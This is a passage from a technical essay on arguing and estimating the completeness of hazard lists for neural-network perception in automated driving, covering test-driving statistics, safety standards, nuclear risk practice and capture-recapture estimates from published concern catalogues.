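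Schnitzer and colleagues exclude adversarial attacks on the basis of the train's risk analysis, but they add that researchers still disagree about whether testing and hardening a network against attacks does much good. The likelihood of an attack is a proper reason, and an assessor who knows of vandalism along the line can dispute the estimate. The disagreement among researchers is a poor reason, since doubts about a remedy don't make the hazard any smaller.

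Schnitzer and colleagues derived their six conditions for natural disturbances from the ODD. For this purpose they assume that the ODD is properly specified, although they note that an inadequate ODD is itself a safety concern and refer readers elsewhere for its treatment. They can't be sure that the six conditions are complete, and they call the search for further unknown conditions counterfactual analysis.

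Schnitzer and colleagues want the search to show that the detector has no unknown weaknesses, but the requirement they derive from this goal is only that the detector score above a threshold on a dataset of counterfactual examples. Every condition in that dataset is already known, so a good score shows that the detector copes with the conditions the search found. How far the score supports a claim of completeness therefore depends on how thorough the search was, and they leave open how to conduct it. A team could have people invent disturbances for a month, or have a program alter images until the detector fails. Either method would be useful, but both could leave weaknesses undiscovered.

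Completeness is also in doubt when a single concern is broken into goals. Synthetic images are a concern for the train because real pictures of railway accidents are scarce. Schnitzer and colleagues split this concern into two goals. The detector should perform about equally well on real and synthetic images, and it should process them in a similar way inside the network. They added the second goal because they didn't trust average performance alone, and they test it by comparing which artificial neurons respond to each kind of image. The addition is sensible, but it depended on someone thinking of it. Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge that breaking a concern into goals can lose information, and that engineers must therefore show that the breakdown is complete too. A team then has to defend the completeness of the list of concerns, of the goals under each concern, and of the conditions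 under each goal.

Measuring completeness as a number can make the difficulty harder to see. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) combines several kinds of evidence in a network of probabilities to estimate how much confidence a safety argument deserves. One input is the completeness of the training data, measured as the extent to which the data cover the relevant scenarios, which somebody must first identify. If a team has identified 40 scenarios and its data cover 38, the result is 95 per cent. If the team has missed ten other relevant scenarios and its data contain none of them, the calculated figure is still 95 per cent, but the true figure is 38 out of 50, or 76 per cent.

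A careful process can thus produce an incomplete list, which is the main weakness of the argument. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote a set of template safety arguments for Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, treat process and completeness as separate claims. In their template for hazard analysis, one group of claims covers how the analysis is done, requiring adequate criteria for judging risk, an appropriate process, and suitably qualified and experienced staff. Another group covers the results, including the claim that the analysis identifies all relevant scenarios. This second group would be unnecessary if a good process were enough to ensure completeness.

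They also suggest strengthening the argument by collecting reasons to doubt it, which they call defeaters. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that a claim is false. If snowdrifts are not on the list, an example would be a report that snow drifting over the rails confused a similar detector. An undercutting defeater only removes a reason to believe the claim, such as the discovery that nobody on the team had ever worked on a line with level crossings. Bloomfield and colleagues name untreated hazards, personal bias and insufficient testing among the typical sources of doubt. They also mention the counter-case, an argument built to refute the claim, and they ran two workshops at which outside experts looked for defeaters.

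Saying that a team followed the method describes only its effort. With a counter-case, the team can also report a test that the list could have failed. For example, three people might have spent two weeks trying to find gaps in the list and found four, which the team then closed. This does not show that there is no fifth gap. Still, a team can make the argument by process before the vehicle has driven at all, which is not possible with the next argument.

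### Whatever is missing is rare

ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) does not require a complete list. It sorts driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether engineers know of them and whether they are hazardous. Manufacturers evaluate the known scenarios under one clause and the residual risk from unknown hazardous ones under another. *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, from the vehicle-testing standards association ASAM, describes the aim as a system that behaves safely in known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to meet further unknown and unsafe ones.

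A manufacturer can measure this without identifying any unknown scenarios. Under the standard, it sets an acceptance criterion, which represents the absence of an unreasonable level of risk. The criterion might be one accident in a given number of kilometres, based on traffic statistics. The manufacturer then sets a validation target, a value it can use to argue that it has met the criterion. One of ISO's examples is driving for a given number of hours without any hazardous behaviour.

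The length of that drive follows from a short calculation. Suppose a hazardous event has the same small probability p in every hour, independently of the other hours. The probability of driving n hours without an event is (1 − p)ⁿ. A large p makes an event-free drive unlikely, so anyone who has seen one can set a limit on p. The usual limit is the value at which an event-free drive would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

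(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

Since ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small, this gives

p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, if an event has not occurred in n trials, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its probability is about 3/n. After 1,000 hours without an event, the limit is about one event in 333 hours.

Suppose a manufacturer wants to show that its car fails to brake for a pedestrian at most once in a million hours. It needs three million hours of driving without such a failure. A hundred test cars, each driving ten hours a day, would need a little over eight years. If one failure occurs during testing, the upper limit on the failure rate after n hours rises to about 4.74/n, and the cars would need almost thirteen years in total.

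Good systems also often fail this test. A car twice as safe as the criterion requires has an average of half a failure per million hours, so its probability of completing three million hours without a failure is e^(−1.5), or 22 per cent. In the other 78 per cent of cases, the manufacturer would have to keep testing a car that is already safe enough.

Deaths are rarer still. Road traffic in the United States causes roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, or one per about 2.8 million hours at an average of 30 mph. The same hundred cars would have to drive for nearly 23 years without a death to show that they do no worse. Waymo's 4,488 cars could cover the distance in about six months, but those cars already carry passengers on public roads, so evidence from a fleet that size comes after the release it was meant to justify.

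The calculation depends on the car staying the same. A software update makes it a different system, so on a strict reading n goes back to zero. If the manufacturer releases new software every six weeks, the hundred cars drive 42,000 hours with each version. Even if no car fails, the limit is then one failure in 14,000 hours, about 71 times worse than the criterion of one in a million.

Engineers want to count the hours from the previous version as evidence for the new one. They can do this if they argue that the change could not have made anything worse. Bloomfield and colleagues provide a template for such cases, with claims that the agreed changes are adequate and that engineers implement and deploy them correctly. But to say which old hours still count, a team has to claim to know every behaviour the update could affect, which is again a claim of completeness. When an update led some Waymo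 cars to drive past stopped school buses, for example, hours driven with the earlier software were no evidence about that behaviour.

The other assumptions are weaker than they look as well. Someone has to notice each event, and if observers miss half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n. The hours are not independent if all the cars run the same software on the same streets, as the closed-ramp incidents in Phoenix showed. And the test drive has to resemble later use. Burton states the real condition as a weighted sum over all inputs i that satisfy the assumptions about the environment:

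(Σ P(i) over permitted inputs with a safe output) / (Σ P(i) over all permitted inputs) ≥ AC

P(i) is the probability of meeting input i on the road, and AC is the lowest acceptable probability of a safe output. Burton points out that nobody can characterise P perfectly for a task as complex as driving. Engineers therefore count failures among the inputs they recorded, as if every input were equally likely, so the result is an approximation.

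The failure rate in use can be several times the rate in testing. Suppose a car fails 0.1 times per million hours in dry weather and 5 times per million hours in rain. The manufacturer tests it in a region where it rains for 2 per cent of the hours, so its overall rate is 0.98 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 5, or about 0.2 per million, and it has a 55 per cent chance of completing three million hours without a failure. The manufacturer then sells it in a region where it rains for 20 per cent of the hours, and the rate rises to 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 5, or about 1.1 per million. Even if the car passed the test, it doesn't meet the criterion there. A manufacturer that had thought of rain would have tested in it, but the same arithmetic applies to conditions that nobody has thought of and so nobody will correct for.

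Still, only this argument provides evidence about every concern at once, including unnamed ones, because a failure interrupts an event-free drive whether or not anyone had imagined its cause. The event-free hours limit how often these concerns do harm in total, but not how many there are, so a manufacturer could meet the criterion with a dozen unlisted concerns if each were very rare.

Manufacturers can gather evidence faster by counting events more frequent than crashes, such as emergency braking. This works if these events and the crashes have the same causes. Nothing forced the cars that drove on past the school buses to brake hard, so a count of emergency braking would probably have missed them.

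The remaining option is to keep counting new concerns after release. The standard's predecessor, ISO (2019), named measures for design, verification and validation. The 2022 edition added a clause on the operation phase, with topics to observe and a process for evaluating and resolving problems, and its introduction gives field monitoring as an example. The same edition notes that an insufficiency can be either known or unknown "at a given point in the system lifecycle". If a concern can be unknown at release and known a year later, evidence of acceptable risk on the day of release cannot be final.

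### Nothing known is missing

The argument by upkeep makes the weakest claim. The engineers say that they know of no missing concern, that they have looked in the places where they would have learned of one, and that they are obliged to revise the list if they find one. This doesn't imply that the list is complete, and they don't claim that it does.

UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products that first appeared in 2020, applies this idea on a large scale. Bloomfield and colleagues cite it as an example of standards that specify outcomes and rely on a structured safety case. It contains long lists of prompts, many with examples and typical mistakes, and a manufacturer must show how its safety case deals with each one. Some prompts are mandatory, but the manufacturer may set others aside if it gives a reason. The standard does not prescribe a particular design or development process.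 The lists collect experience from earlier systems, so that a company doesn't have to learn from its own accidents what others already know.

Unlike an entry in a table of hazards, a prompt has to be answered with evidence rather than a marked box. If a prompt asks how the car recognises people in unusual clothing or postures, an assessor will want to see the images and the results. While collecting them, the team may come across a case that the prompt doesn't mention, such as someone in an inflatable costume. The assessor can check that the team has answered every prompt. The prompts don't have to be exhaustive, since the standard also expects manufacturers to collect data from the field and update the safety case with it.

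Nuclear engineers have faced this problem for longer and call it completeness uncertainty. A probabilistic risk assessment of a nuclear power station traces sequences of failures that could damage the reactor core and adds up their frequencies. Guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty about the total. Parameter uncertainty concerns the numbers, such as how often a pump fails to start. Model uncertainty concerns how something behaves, such as a seal when it overheats. Completeness uncertainty concerns contributions to the risk that the assessment omits.

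The guidance divides completeness uncertainty according to whether analysts know about the omission. They may have knowingly left out fires or earthquakes because the analysis would have taken too much work. In that case they can estimate an upper limit for the omitted risk, or extend the model if the decision depends on it. The exclusion of adversarial attacks from the train's safety case is an omission of this type. Analysts can't calculate the risk from contributions that nobody has identified, so the regulator relies on several independent barriers, generous safety margins, and monitoring of the plant after a change. It treats the calculated risk as one consideration among several, so the plant can still be protected against risks the assessment missed.

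This attitude goes back to an early dispute. In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis examined the first large reactor risk study and concluded that such an analysis can never be complete in a mathematical sense. The group thought analysts could aim for reasonable assurance that they had left out only small contributions to the risk. The accident at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011 showed how demanding that standard is. Most assessments until then had treated each reactor separately, but a single tsunami led to meltdowns in three of the plant's reactors. Engineers knew that a site could have several reactors and had thought it tolerable to leave out accidents involving more than one, which suggests that known omissions deserve as much suspicion as unknown ones.

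For driving, the nuclear approach would mean building a car that stays safe even when the list is wrong, for example by slowing down when its sensors give conflicting readings. The comparison is limited because a reactor's design changes slowly and its operators control who and what comes near it. A driving company may change its software several times a year, and anyone can appear in front of its cars. The company has less time to learn from experience before that experience is out of date.

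An obvious objection to basing a claim of completeness on upkeep of the list is that it rewards ignorance. A team that never reads incident reports can truthfully say it knows of no missing concern. A promise to revise the list later also does little for anyone already harmed by the problem that prompts the revision.

Both complaints are weaker if the duty is specific. A team can state which sources it watches (its own cars, recalls by competitors, new research), how soon after an event someone must compare it with the list, and who decides. The assessor can then test the claim by picking an incident from another company, such as the police officer hidden by passing traffic in May 2026, and asking for the record of that comparison. If there is none, the claim to know of no omission fails, whatever the list contains. The record of revisions is also evidence. If a list gained four entries from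 other companies' incidents and none from the team's own accidents, the process has been working. A list that has not changed in three years is either very good or neglected, and the record of comparisons would show which.

Someone also has to be responsible for maintaining the list. A standards body can revise its standard, and a manufacturer can require its staff to maintain a list for as long as its cars are on the road. A catalogue in a research paper has only its authors to maintain it. Abrecht and colleagues revised the Bosch list after four years, but nobody could have required them to, and a manufacturer that adopts the fourteen concerns today can't assume they will revise it again. If the manufacturer's argument for completeness relies on the list being maintained, the manufacturer has to maintain it.

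## Can the number of missing concerns be estimated from how far lists agree?

None of these arguments shows how many concerns a catalogue is missing. Ecologists use the overlap between two catches to estimate how many animals they haven't caught, and safety engineers could try the same with two lists of concerns.

Suppose an ecologist catches some fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back. Once they have mixed with the others, she makes a second catch. If a quarter of the fish in it are marked, she probably marked about a quarter of all the fish in the lake. Ecologists call this method capture-recapture.

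With lists of concerns, the entries on the first list are the marked fish. If the lists have n₁ and n₂ entries and share m of them, and N is the unknown total, then

m / n₂ ≈ n₁ / N, so N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

In an invented example, one group lists 30 concerns, another lists 24, and 18 are on both lists. The estimated total is 30 × 24 / 18 = 40. Together the lists contain 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different concerns, so about four are missing from both.

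This only works if the second group found the shared entries without help from the first. Suppose it found 12 of them independently and copied the other six. Then m = 12, the estimate becomes 60, and 24 concerns are missing instead of four. These figures assume that the second group would have found six different concerns in place of the copied ones. If it would instead have listed only 18 concerns, the estimate is 30 × 18 / 12 = 45. A reader of the two published lists can't tell which of these cases applies.

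The formula also fails when the lists share nothing, because it then divides by zero. Chapman's correction avoids this:

N ≈ (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

For the invented lists, the correction gives 39.8, almost the same as before. *Context Engineering* (2026), a practitioner's method for working with AI assistants, applies it to a case in which a reviewer found 12 defects and the AI model that had built the software found none of them. The result, 1 × 13 / 1 − 1 = 12, just repeats the reviewer's count, because a searcher who finds nothing provides no information about what is left. It is therefore not evidence that no defects remain. Two lists of 12 and 9 entries with nothing in common would give 129.

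### Estimates from several lists

With more than two lists, engineers can use a lower bound named after the statistician Anne Chao. Let t be the number of lists, f₁ the number of concerns that appear on exactly one list, and f₂ the number that appear on exactly two. The number on no list, f₀, is then at least about

f₀ ≥ (t − 1)/t × f₁² / (2 × f₂)

The same idea is used in software inspection. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) describes the assumption that the total number of defects is high when many are found by only one inspector and low when many are found by several. For the invented lists, f₁ and f₂ are both 18, so f₀ is at least 4.5.

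It is a lower bound because some concerns are harder to find than others. If each list contains concern i with probability pᵢ, an inequality from algebra (Cauchy–Schwarz) guarantees that

(Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᵗ⁻¹)² ≤ Σ (1 − pᵢ)ᵗ × Σ pᵢ²(1 − pᵢ)ᵗ⁻²

Apart from constant factors, the sum on the left is the expected number of concerns found once, and the sums on the right are the expected numbers never found and found twice. The two sides are equal only if all concerns are equally easy to find. Otherwise the true number of missing concerns is higher than the bound.

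The Good–Turing estimate answers a different question, which is how likely the next observation is to be of a kind nobody has seen yet. If n observations include f₁ kinds that occurred exactly once, the probability is about

U ≈ f₁ / n

Suppose engineers have diagnosed 200 perception failures on the road, and six of the causes occurred only once. The chance that the next failure has a new cause is about 6 in 200, or 3 per cent. That could mean one missing concern that causes 3 per cent of failures, or thirty that each cause 0.1 per cent.

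*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) tests an estimate of the same form, s/n, on synthetic populations of software bugs, where the true value is known. At a sample size of 25, the average estimate was 29.3 per cent and the true value 27.7 per cent. The average estimate was at or above the true value at every sample size. This is because the expected value of f₁/n, Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, is slightly larger than the expected unseen share, Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. These are averages, so a single estimate can still be too low.

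The Good–Turing formula suits failures better than lists. The two invented lists have 54 entries in total, 18 of which appear on only one list, so the formula gives a one-in-three chance that the next entry is new, although capture-recapture suggests that only a tenth of all concerns are missing. Good–Turing in effect describes the situation one observation earlier. Removing one of 200 failures makes no difference, but removing one of two lists leaves only a single list.

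### What four published lists give

Four lists about neural networks can serve as a test. Willers and colleagues at Bosch list nine concerns, Schnitzer and colleagues list 24 AI hazards, and the other two lists are shorter.

In *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems*, Timo Sämann of Valeo and two Volkswagen engineers proposed five insufficiencies: lack of generalisation, robustness, explainability, plausibility and efficiency. They claim "comprehensive coverage" because, they argue, a weakness appears when the input changes or when someone questions the network's inner workings, analyses its prediction or considers the hardware it needs. The list covers a finished network fairly well, but the paper treats faults in the data specification or training process separately, as "acquired reasons" that reinforce the insufficiencies.

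*Structuring the Safety Argumentation for Deep Neural Network Based Perception* (Schwalbe, Knie and colleagues, 2020) names four insufficiencies: black-box nature, simple performance issues, incorrect internal logic and instability. Schwalbe's 2022 thesis, *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance*, distinguishes three main types of error, concerning simple generalisation, robustness and internal logic. The thesis still treats the black-box nature of networks as important, but no longer lists it as one of the types.

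Comparing the lists requires deciding which entries match, and the table shows two ways to do this. Under a narrow reading, two entries match only if they name the same problem, such as brittleness and lack of robustness. Under a broad reading, entries that largely overlap also match, such as unreliable confidence and lack of plausibility, because the latter includes overconfident predictions.

| Lists compared (entries) | Narrow matches | Estimated total | Broad matches | Estimated total |
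|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willers (9) and Sämann (5) | 2 | 23 | 4 | 11 |
| Willers (9) and Schwalbe (4) | 2 | 18 | 3 | 12 |
| Sämann (5) and Schwalbe (4) | 2 | 10 | 4 | 5 |
| Willers (9) and Schnitzer (24) | 8 | 27 | 9 | 24 |
| Sämann (5) and Schnitzer (24) | 2 | 60 | 5 | 24 |
| Schwalbe (4) and Schnitzer (24) | 2 | 48 | 3 | 32 |

The estimates range from 5 to 60. Another reader would code some pairs differently, and because the lists are so short, one changed match can alter an estimate substantially. For example, a third match between the Willers and Sämann lists would lower the narrow estimate from 23 to 15.

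Sometimes the entries can't be paired one to one. Three of the Bosch concerns (unrepresentative data, change over time and rare situations) fall under Sämann's lack of generalisation. Counted from the Bosch side, six of the nine concerns have a counterpart among Sämann's five, so the formula gives 9 × 5 / 6 = 7.5 concerns in total, fewer than the nine Bosch listed.

The estimate also depends on how finely a list divides its concerns. When Abrecht and colleagues revised the Bosch list, they split the concern about unrepresentative data into four. That change alone turns nine entries into twelve, and with the same two narrow matches, comparing the list with Sämann's gives an estimated total of 30 concerns instead of 23. The estimate rises even though the same people had only described one problem more finely, without discovering any new ones.

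The Schnitzer list shows how much the estimate depends on where entries came from. Counting the counterparts of all nine Bosch concerns as matches gives an estimated total of 9 × 24 / 9 = 24, with nothing missing. Counting only the three for which the source table doesn't cite the Bosch paper gives 72. For two of those three, the table cites a survey that one of the Bosch authors co-wrote, and excluding them as well gives 216.

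One can also argue for 24, because each of the nine counterparts has at least one source that no Bosch engineer wrote, so Schnitzer and colleagues might have found all nine without the Bosch paper. But we can't tell from a table of citations what they would have listed if they had never seen that paper.

Chao's bound, which uses all four lists at once, also depends on the coding. On the narrow reading there are 30 different concerns, with 22 on only one list and six on exactly two, which gives a total of at least 60. On a broad reading there are 25, with 15 on only one list and six on exactly two, which gives a total of at least 39. The broad reading also requires a decision about lack of plausibility, which overlaps with both unreliable confidence and incorrect internal logic, two concerns that have little to do with each other. The figure of 39 treats internal logic as a separate concern.

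### In which direction the errors go

When one list copies from another, their overlap is too large and the estimate of missing concerns is too low. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) is an extreme case, because it openly adopts Sämann's five categories. Comparing the two lists gives an estimated total of 5 × 5 / 5 = 5, which implies that no concerns are missing. The other lists are less dependent on each other, but the Schwalbe paper cites both the Willers and the Sämann papers, shares an author with each, and names Willers and both of Sämann's co-authors in its acknowledgements. Its matches with those lists are therefore weak evidence that few concerns are missing.

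The estimate is also too low when some concerns are easier to find than others, even if nobody copies. Suppose there are 20 obvious concerns that any group has a 90 per cent chance of finding, and 20 obscure ones that it has a 10 per cent chance of finding. Two independent groups would each list about 20 concerns and share about 16.4 of them. The estimated total is 20 × 20 / 16.4 = 24.4, and the two lists together already contain 23.6. Less than one concern seems to be missing, but the true number is more than 16. Chao's bound also gives 24.4, which is correct as a lower bound but doesn't help anyone decide whether to release a car.

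This problem probably matters most for neural networks. Brittleness and opacity are standard textbook topics, so they appear on all four lists. A concern that only an annotator or an accident investigator would notice could have almost no chance of being found by any group of machine-learning engineers. Agreement among such groups, however strong, gives no information about concerns that none of them could find.

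Other faults make the estimate too high. Two groups may describe the same problem in different words, or one may list causes while the other lists missing properties, and a reader who matches entries too strictly will miss the overlap. The estimate will also be too high if a group deliberately concentrates on what earlier lists left out.

Differences in scope also raise the estimate. Sixteen of the 22 single concerns in the narrow count come from the Schnitzer list, including users' privacy and poor development documentation. Authors who write about driving perception might leave these out even if they know about them, but the formula treats every such omission as a failure to find the concern.

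When lists are short, chance can make the estimate too high or too low. For the narrow comparison of the Willers and Sämann lists, Chapman's formula gives a total of 19 concerns, and the usual formula for its uncertainty gives a 95 per cent range of about 7 to 31. The two lists already contain 12 different concerns, so the lower part of the range is impossible, while the upper end would mean that 19 are missing. This calculation also assumes that the concerns were matched correctly.

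These errors can offset each other. If copying lowers an estimate by ten and careless matching raises it by ten, the result looks plausible only because the two errors cancel. When overlooked matches inflate the number of concerns that appear on only one list, Chao's figure is also no longer a safe lower bound. For the published lists, nobody can tell whether the total of 39 or 60 is too high or too low.

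### Where engineers have tried the statistics

In software inspections, several people read the same document and note its defects, and capture-recapture helps decide whether they can stop. The method needs little data. For two inspectors, *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) lists three numbers: the defects that only the first detected, those that only the second detected, and those that both detected. The paper estimates a defect rate across many items, which it contrasts with the more common task of estimating a fixed number of defects in a single item, such as a program.

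A catalogue of concerns, like a single program, has one unknown total. But inspectors of a program can easily check whether they mean the same defect by pointing to a line of code. They also read the same pages for the same purpose, whereas each of the four lists has its own subject and level of detail. An organisation that inspects many documents can also learn from its past results. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* describes a planning model based on about 150 inspections and another method that needs more than 100. There aren't that many independent lists of concerns about driving perception.

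People often apply capture-recapture hoping that a few reviewers will be enough. *Context Engineering* calculates that two independent tools that each find 55 per cent of defects will together find 1 − 0.45 × 0.45, or about 80 per cent. This is correct if the tools' misses are independent. If the tools tend to miss the same defects, as reviewers who learned from the same papers may, the combined figure falls towards 55 per cent.

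*Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) uses the coupon collector's problem, which is to work out how many packets a collector must buy to get every picture in a series. The pictures stand for types of traffic scenario, such as a lane change or a car cutting in.

The researchers start with recorded driving and count how often each known type of scenario occurs. They then add an imaginary type with probability p_new and reduce the other probabilities so that the total is still 1. A computer draws scenarios at random until every type has appeared, and repeats this many times. S is the number of scenarios that would reveal all types in, say, 99 per cent of the runs. If the recordings contain more than S scenarios and no new type has turned up, the list counts as complete for types with a probability of at least p_new.

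In one of their examples, with 45 known types of highway scenario and p_new = 0.0001, the number of scenarios needed, S, was 46,561. The database held 50,000, so collection could stop. With p_new = 0.00001, S rose to 512,982 and collection had to continue. Three of the four distributions they tested, including this one, were invented.

The number of known types hardly mattered. For p_new = 0.001 and a certainty of 95 per cent, S was 2,991 with 15 types and 3,001 with 45. Hauer and colleagues explain that the rarest type takes so long to appear that the others have usually appeared by then. If the imaginary type is the rarest, the simulation comes close to the rule of three, which gives 3 / 0.001 = 3,000. The simulation improves on the rule most when some known types are very rare. For a city distribution with 30 types, several of them very rare, S was 46,007 at the same settings.

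Because this approach uses traffic data, it avoids the problem of experts who have read the same papers. But Hauer and colleagues warn that more data from flat country are unlikely to reveal scenarios that occur in the mountains. They also acknowledge that p_new is hard to choose, that they assume independent samples, and that different clustering methods produce different numbers of scenario types.

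A new type also has to be recognisable when it appears. One of their distributions came from earlier work in which people had defined six types by hand and assigned all the data to them, so more driving could not have added a seventh. Similarly, no new concern would appear if engineers assigned every road failure to one of the fourteen Bosch concerns, some of which are broad enough to cover almost any failure.

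Later work has addressed easier questions. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) also uses the coupon collector's problem to find how many samples are needed before all known categories appear. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) uses more than 200,000 scenarios in ten categories from a highway dataset and shows that 100 per cent coverage is possible under certain conditions. It leaves measuring the completeness of the data and scenarios to future research.

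### How much one team finds

The most direct test of lists is to give several teams the same system and count the hazards each one finds. Around 1990, a European benchmark exercise had eleven teams assess the same ammonia plant, and their risk estimates differed by several orders of magnitude. This spread shows that the choice of team matters, but it doesn't show what share of the hazards each team identified.

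Usability research has measured such shares for problems in user interfaces rather than hazards. In four experiments that Jakob Nielsen and Rolf Molich published in 1990, individual evaluators found on average between 20 and 51 per cent of the known problems. The combined findings of three to five evaluators covered a much larger share. These are shares of known problems, so the shares of all problems may have been lower.

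Hazard analysts work in teams and follow a method, so they may do better than single evaluators. But even if each team found a third of the concerns, five independent teams would together miss (2/3)⁵, or 13 per cent. If each team had only a 5 per cent chance of finding an obscure concern, all five would miss it 77 per cent of the time.

### A study that could give a credible number

A credible estimate of how many machine-learning concerns are missing would need lists written for the purpose. Organisers would choose one perception network and describe its training process, sensors and operational design domain (ODD). They would fix the scope in advance and divide entries by the rule that Abrecht and colleagues use.

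Two teams would not be enough for a reliable estimate. Suppose there are 40 concerns and each team finds 30 per cent of them, or 12. Two teams would then share 3.6 on average. By chance they might share two, which would give an estimated total of 72, or five, which would give 29. With eight teams, about eight concerns would appear on exactly one list and about twelve on exactly two. Chao's formula would then give an estimate of about two concerns missing from all the lists, which is correct in this simple case.

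The teams should come from different employers and professions, such as data annotation, accident investigation and railway engineering. They would work separately for the same length of time and record what they had read beforehand. The organisers could give a published catalogue to four teams chosen at random and withhold it from the other four. If the teams with the catalogue agreed with each other much more often than the teams without it, the difference would measure how much reading the same list distorts the estimate.

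Two people who don't know which team wrote which entry would then match the lists independently, using written rules. The organisers would publish how often the two disagreed, and calculate the estimate for a narrow and a broad reading. If the results were 45 and 50, the estimate would depend little on how the entries were matched. If they were 39 and 60, as with the published lists, the granularity rule would have failed and the estimate would not be worth using.

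The organisers also need to check the estimate against a known total. They could plant 20 flaws in the project without telling the teams, for example by mislabelling cyclists at night or by putting neighbouring video frames into both the training and the test data. If the estimate based on the planted flaws alone came to 12, the method would be missing 40 per cent of them, and its estimate for the real concerns would probably be too low as well. The real concerns could be harder to find than the planted flaws, because somebody had already thought of the planted ones.

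After the study, engineers could run the network for a year and diagnose its failures without first looking at the teams' lists. The engineers could then use Good–Turing to estimate the chance that the next failure has a cause not yet seen, and count the causes that no team had listed. With eight teams of three people working for two days, the listing would take 48 person-days, which is little compared with the years of driving that a statistical test of the whole car requires. The diagnoses would take much longer, because someone has to find out why the network missed an object, and companies rarely publish that.
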